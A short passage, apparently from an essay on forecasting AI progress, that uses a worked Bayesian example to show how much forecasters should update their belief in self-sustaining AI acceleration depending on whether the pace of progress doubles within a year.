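None of these results would be decisive, so forecasters should decide in advance how much each would change their estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a self-sustaining acceleration is under way. If it is, they give the pace of AI progress a 70 percent chance of doubling again within a year, and if it isn't, a 20 percent chance. They should then raise their 50 percent estimate to 78 percent if the pace doubles and lower it to 27 percent if it doesn't.
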